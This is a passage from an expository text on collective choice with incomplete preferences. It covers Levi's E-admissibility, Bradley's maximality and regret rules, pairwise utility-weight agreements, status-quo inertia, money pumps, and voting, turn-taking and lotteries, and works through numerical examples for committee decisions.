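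The two tests agree if the group can toss a coin, because a fair toss between (10,0) and (0,10) is worth (5,5) and so rules out (4,4). Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues prove a general version for convex sets of priors in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. If the set is closed, for any option that is not best under any prior, some lottery over the options that are best under at least one prior has a higher expected utility under every prior. This also holds if the set is open and there are finitely many options, but it can fail if the set includes only part of its boundary. Levi replies that such lotteries are usually unavailable. He points out that if they were always available, no one could ever face a choice between just two options.

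Bradley prefers maximality in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*. One reason is that (4,4) passes Levi's test against either (10,0) or (0,10) alone, but fails when all three options are available. Levi accepts this, because choosing an option commits a person only to the view that it is best under one accepted function.

The difficulty grows if the group breaks ties by security, as Levi allows, and chooses the E-admissible option with the highest minimum value. Between (10,0) and (4,4), it chooses (4,4). If (0,10) is added, (4,4) is no longer E-admissible. The two remaining options both have a minimum of 0, so the group may now choose (10,0), which it rejected before.

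Applying the security rule to all the options avoids this, but the rule then violates independence. Suppose a team prefers (2,8) to (10,0) because its lowest score is 2 rather than 0. If the team has a one-half chance of getting (0,6) whatever it chooses, the expected scores become (1,7) for the first option and (5,3) for the second, so the team switches to (10,0).

Both tests can also keep options that look poor. Bradley gives an example of two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One pays £1 if the next toss lands heads. The other pays a tiny amount for certain, plus £1 if the next ten tosses all land heads. The second bet passes both tests, even though it is better only if the coin almost never or almost always lands heads.

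Bradley suggests minimising the greatest possible regret, a rule that excludes it. An option's regret under a given function is how far it falls short of the best option available. Oddly, under this rule, adding an option to the menu can make the group choose one it had rejected. Between (10,0) and (4,4), the greatest regrets are 4 and 6, so the group takes (10,0), and by symmetry it takes (0,10) over (4,4). With all three on the menu, the greatest regrets of (10,0), (0,10) and (4,4) are 10, 10 and 6, so the group takes (4,4), which lost both pairwise comparisons.

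Gerasimou (2012), in *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice*, models people who choose a maximal option only if it is also better than something else on the menu. If the menu is (3,1), (1,3) and (2,1), they choose (3,1), because (1,3) is better than neither of the others. If no option is better than another, they choose nothing. A committee that followed this rule would give a lot of power to whoever writes the menu, because adding a poor option can decide the result.

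Bradley concludes that a reasonable choice must be maximal, but that being maximal is not enough, and that every stricter rule in the comparison has some flaw. Levi's test seems reasonable for a team that accepts weighted sums, but it still allows both (10,0) and (0,10).

### Agreements between pairs of people

If the gaps in the shared order come from disagreement between people with complete preferences, the group can fill them by agreeing how much each person's utility counts. Baucells and Shapley show that people may only need to agree on this in pairs. They require the preferences of coalitions to satisfy the *extended Pareto rule*. If two coalitions with no members in common both find x at least as good as y, so does the combined coalition, and it strictly prefers x if either of the two does.

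By Harsanyi's theorem, if two people have a complete joint preference that follows this rule, their joint utility is a weighted average of their own utilities, with both weights positive. Baucells and Sarin point out in *Group Decisions With Multiple Criteria* (2002) that a single compromise can therefore settle every disagreement between them.

Ann, Ben and Cara's weights on safety, speed and comfort produced a majority cycle earlier. If Ann and Ben settle on a weight of 0.4 for safety, and Ben and Cara settle on 0.4 for comfort, these weights determine the rest of the table.

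| | Safety | Speed | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Cara | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Ann and Ben | 0.4 | 0.367 | 0.233 |
| Ben and Cara | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
| All three | 0.375 | 0.325 | 0.3 |

The compromise on safety is two thirds of the way from Ben's weight to Ann's, so Ann's utility counts twice as much as Ben's. The compromise on comfort is halfway between Ben's weight and Cara's, so their utilities count equally.

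We next apply the rule to Cara and the coalition of Ann and Ben. The group's function must be an average of Cara's and the coalition's, so Ann still counts twice as much as Ben. Applying the rule to Ann and the coalition of Ben and Cara shows that Ben and Cara still count equally. The weights on Ann, Ben and Cara must therefore be in the ratio 2 : 1 : 1. The three designs in the cycle each had a score of 1 on one quality and 0 on the others, so the group now ranks the safe design first, the fast one second and the comfortable one last. The group's complete ranking follows from the two agreements and is not an assumption of the theorem.

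One unit of Ben's utility counts as much as half a unit of Ann's, and one unit of Cara's counts as much as one of Ben's. One unit of Cara's must therefore count as much as half a unit of Ann's, which leaves Ann and Cara nothing to negotiate. If they separately agreed to count equally, no group ranking could satisfy the rule. Baucells and Shapley call this consistency condition "no arbitrage", because exchange rates between three currencies must be consistent in the same way.

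A pair that made a second, inconsistent compromise would also break the rule. In an example from Baucells and Sarin, two people value $0 at 0 and $1,000 at 1. One values $200 at 0.2 and $500 at 0.5, and the other values them at 0.4 and 0.75. They agree on 0.55 for $500, which puts 80% of the weight on the first person and implies a joint value of 0.24 for $200. If they choose 0.32 instead, they get this result:

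| Lottery | First person | Second person | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of $500 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 75% chance of $200, 12% chance of $1,000 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.36 |

Each person prefers the chance of $500, but as a group they prefer the other lottery. Baucells and Sarin advise people to try compromises on several outcomes, check that the compromises are consistent, and look at the resulting ranking, since someone may have conceded more than she realised.

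For n people, n − 1 pairwise agreements on exchange rates are enough if they form a *spanning tree*, a network that connects everyone without a loop. Ten people, for example, need nine agreements, although there are 45 pairs. The exchange rate between any other two people is the product of the rates along the path that connects them.

The theorem requires that no person's utility function be a combination of two other people's functions. This fails for three people who care only about safety and speed. In an example adapted from Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences*, Ann, Ben and Cara put weights of 0, 0.5 and 1 on safety. Ann and Ben settle on 0.25, Ben and Cara on 0.75, Ann and Cara on 0.375, and all three on 0.4375. Every joint weight lies between the weights of the coalitions that combine to form it, so the extended Pareto rule holds.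 But the exchange rates are inconsistent, because Ben counts the same as each of the others while Ann counts more than Cara.

Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi also show that without the part of the rule about strict preferences, a group may have a hierarchy in which the joint ranking depends only on the most senior members present.

Larger coalitions can replace pairs under a stronger condition. Baucells and Samet (2018), in *Coalition preferences with individual prospects*, assume that each person cares about something that leaves everyone else indifferent, the same diversity of tastes assumed in the theorems on Bewley preferences. They prove that if two coalitions have complete preferences and share a member, the combined coalition also has complete preferences. The shared member provides a common unit for the two sets of weights. A company could therefore let overlapping committees settle their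 own trade-offs, and this would produce a ranking for the whole company if the overlaps connected everyone.

Baucells and Samet give a counterexample with four people whose utilities depend on only three independent scores. The first and second people form a complete pair, and the second, third and fourth form a complete coalition, yet all four together still can't rank some options. Their condition requires at least as many independent scores as people, so a large group that judges designs only on safety and speed can't meet it.

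All these theorems assume that each person has complete preferences, so they don't help Ann and Ben if both are undecided about how to weigh safety against speed. Even with complete preferences, someone has to accept a rate of exchange between people's utilities, and no theorem guarantees that two people will agree on one.

### Keeping the status quo

A group that can't agree on weights can keep what it has until everyone prefers a change. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, proposes a similar rule for individuals, which he calls *inertia*. Someone who can't rank all her options stays with the status quo unless she prefers an alternative. Bewley stresses that rationality allows inertia but doesn't require it.

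Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, points out that people can stick with what they have even if their preferences don't change with their possessions. Bossert and Suzumura (2007), in *Non-deteriorating Choice Without Full Transitivity*, study a related standard for both individuals and groups, which requires a choice to be at least as good as some reference option, such as the status quo.

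In a committee, this rule gives every member a veto. It requires no weights or comparisons between people. If each change is an improvement in the shared order, a series of changes can't end below its starting point, because the order is transitive. Schervish and colleagues prove a similar result for bets. If each bet in a finite collection is the only acceptable choice when the alternative is not betting, the bets can't add up to a certain loss.

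One drawback is that the result depends on where the group starts. A group that starts with either (3,1) or (1,3) keeps it. This seems harmless if the members are undecided, but if they disagree, it favours those who like the status quo.

The committee can also miss improvements by voting on proposals one at a time. Suppose one proposal would add (3,−2) to the current scores and another would add (−2,3). Each is unranked against no change, so the committee rejects both, although together they would add (1,1). Levi discusses a similar worry raised by the statistician Peter Walley and replies that anyone who expects to face both decisions should consider them together. A committee would do this by voting on packages of proposals.

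Inertia can also do harm when people don't plan for new options. In one of Bewley's examples, someone will earn 3 next year if times are bad and 5 if they are good, and she can borrow against this income to spend now. She puts the probability of bad times between 1/6 and 1/3. Borrowing 2 is a reasonable plan if she ignores the possibility of insurance. Insurance then becomes available, paying 2 in bad times for every 1 she gives up in good times. Buying it would help her if the probability of bad times is 1/3 and hurt her if it is 1/6, so under inertia she declines. But she could have planned to borrow slightly more and to buy a little insurance if anyone offered it. That plan is better under every probability in her range, however unlikely the offer was.

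### Moving between unranked options

Suppose a less cautious group may accept any change that its order doesn't rank as worse. Let a⁺ be (3.1,1), b be (1,3) and a be (3,1). The group may move from a⁺ to b and then from b to a, because the order ranks neither pair. It ends with a design that is less safe than a⁺ and no faster. If someone then offers to restore a⁺ for a small fee, the group has a reason to pay, and the sequence can start again.

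Philosophers call this a *money pump*. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) uses such arguments to defend every axiom of expected utility theory, including completeness. But a group with gaps in its order is not forced to make these moves, and it can avoid the loss in several ways. One is inertia, which blocks the move from a⁺ to b.

If the group knows in advance what it will be able to choose, it can compare whole plans. Here it can plan to keep a⁺, to stop at b, or to go on to a. The plan that ends at a is worse than keeping a⁺, so the group rejects it and may adopt either of the others. Bewley makes the same point about an individual, whose separate choices may look intransitive but can't form a money pump if they all belong to an undominated plan.

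The group must then stick to the plan. Once it has reached b, its order gives it no reason to refuse a. Gustafsson argues against relying on *resolute choice*, which means following an earlier plan even when one would now choose differently. But a and b are unranked, so the plan doesn't require anyone to act against a preference, and sticking to it seems much easier than resolute choice usually is.

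A group that can't foresee its options can instead keep a record and refuse anything worse than an option it has already given up. If it gave up a⁺ for b, it would then refuse to trade b for a, because a is worse than a⁺. Another group that has the same order but started at b could still accept a, so we can't predict a group's choices from its order and current menu alone. A committee whose members change would need a written record. The rule also needs an exception for when every remaining option is worse than something the group has given up.

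After a long history of choices, such a group may behave almost as if it had a completion. Once it has given up a⁺ for b, it treats b as better than a. But it settles each gap in the order only when it has to choose, and the shared order doesn't determine how.

### Votes, turns and lots

If the members have different completions, they can also vote. Majority voting on each pair avoids cycles when the shared order has width at most two and the number of voters is odd. With greater width, a series of votes can end below its starting point, as in this example:

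| | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Ann | b, a⁺, a, c |
| Ben | a⁺, a, c, b |
| Cara | c, b, a⁺, a |

The group starts with a⁺. Ann and Cara vote to replace it with b, Ben and Cara vote to replace b with c, and Ann and Ben vote to replace c with a. The group ends with a, even though everyone prefers a⁺ to a and took part in every vote. Using a fixed completion of the shared order prevents this. If only safety and speed matter, for example, the group can use the completion with the median weight. But a lasting majority then always gets its way. If Ann and Ben both put a weight of 0.8 on safety and Cara puts 0.2, the median is 0.8 and Cara never has any influence.

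Taking turns or drawing lots gives Cara a share of the decisions. When the group draws lots, it picks one member at random and follows her completion. No member has a reason to misreport her completion, because her report matters only if the group picks her. Any option she then chooses is maximal in the shared order, because her completion keeps all of that order's strict preferences.

The lottery can still be worse than another available option. Bradley gives an example with three options, valued at (2,−2), (−2,2) and (1,1). All three are maximal, but a fair toss between the first two has an expected value of (0,0), which is lower than (1,1) on both scores. If Ann gives the first score a weight of 0.8 and Ben gives it 0.2, she would choose (2,−2) and he would choose (−2,2). Both would rather have (1,1) than toss a coin to decide who chooses.

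Turn-taking has the same advantages and drawbacks without the chance element. Suppose Ann and Ben face the same menu twice and the scores add up:

| Menu | Total if they take turns | Total if they compromise twice |
|---|---|---|
| (10,0), (0,10), (4,4) | (10,10) | (8,8) |
| (2,−2), (−2,2), (1,1) | (0,0) | (2,2) |

Taking turns is better for both scores than the poor compromise (4,4) on the first menu, but it misses the good compromise (1,1) on the second. Turns are also fair only if the decisions matter about equally. If Ann decides in a year with one small project and Ben decides in a year with a large one, both get a turn, but Ben gets most of the power.

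Taking turns can leave everyone worse off when decisions affect each other. If Ann decides whether to make her change to the shared design and Ben then decides about his, they reach (−1,−1), as they did when they acted separately. Drawing lots once for both decisions is better, since the result is either (2,−3) or (−3,2), with an expected score of (−0.5,−0.5). But both would still prefer (0,0), so before drawing lots they should check whether the menu contains an option that everyone prefers to the draw.
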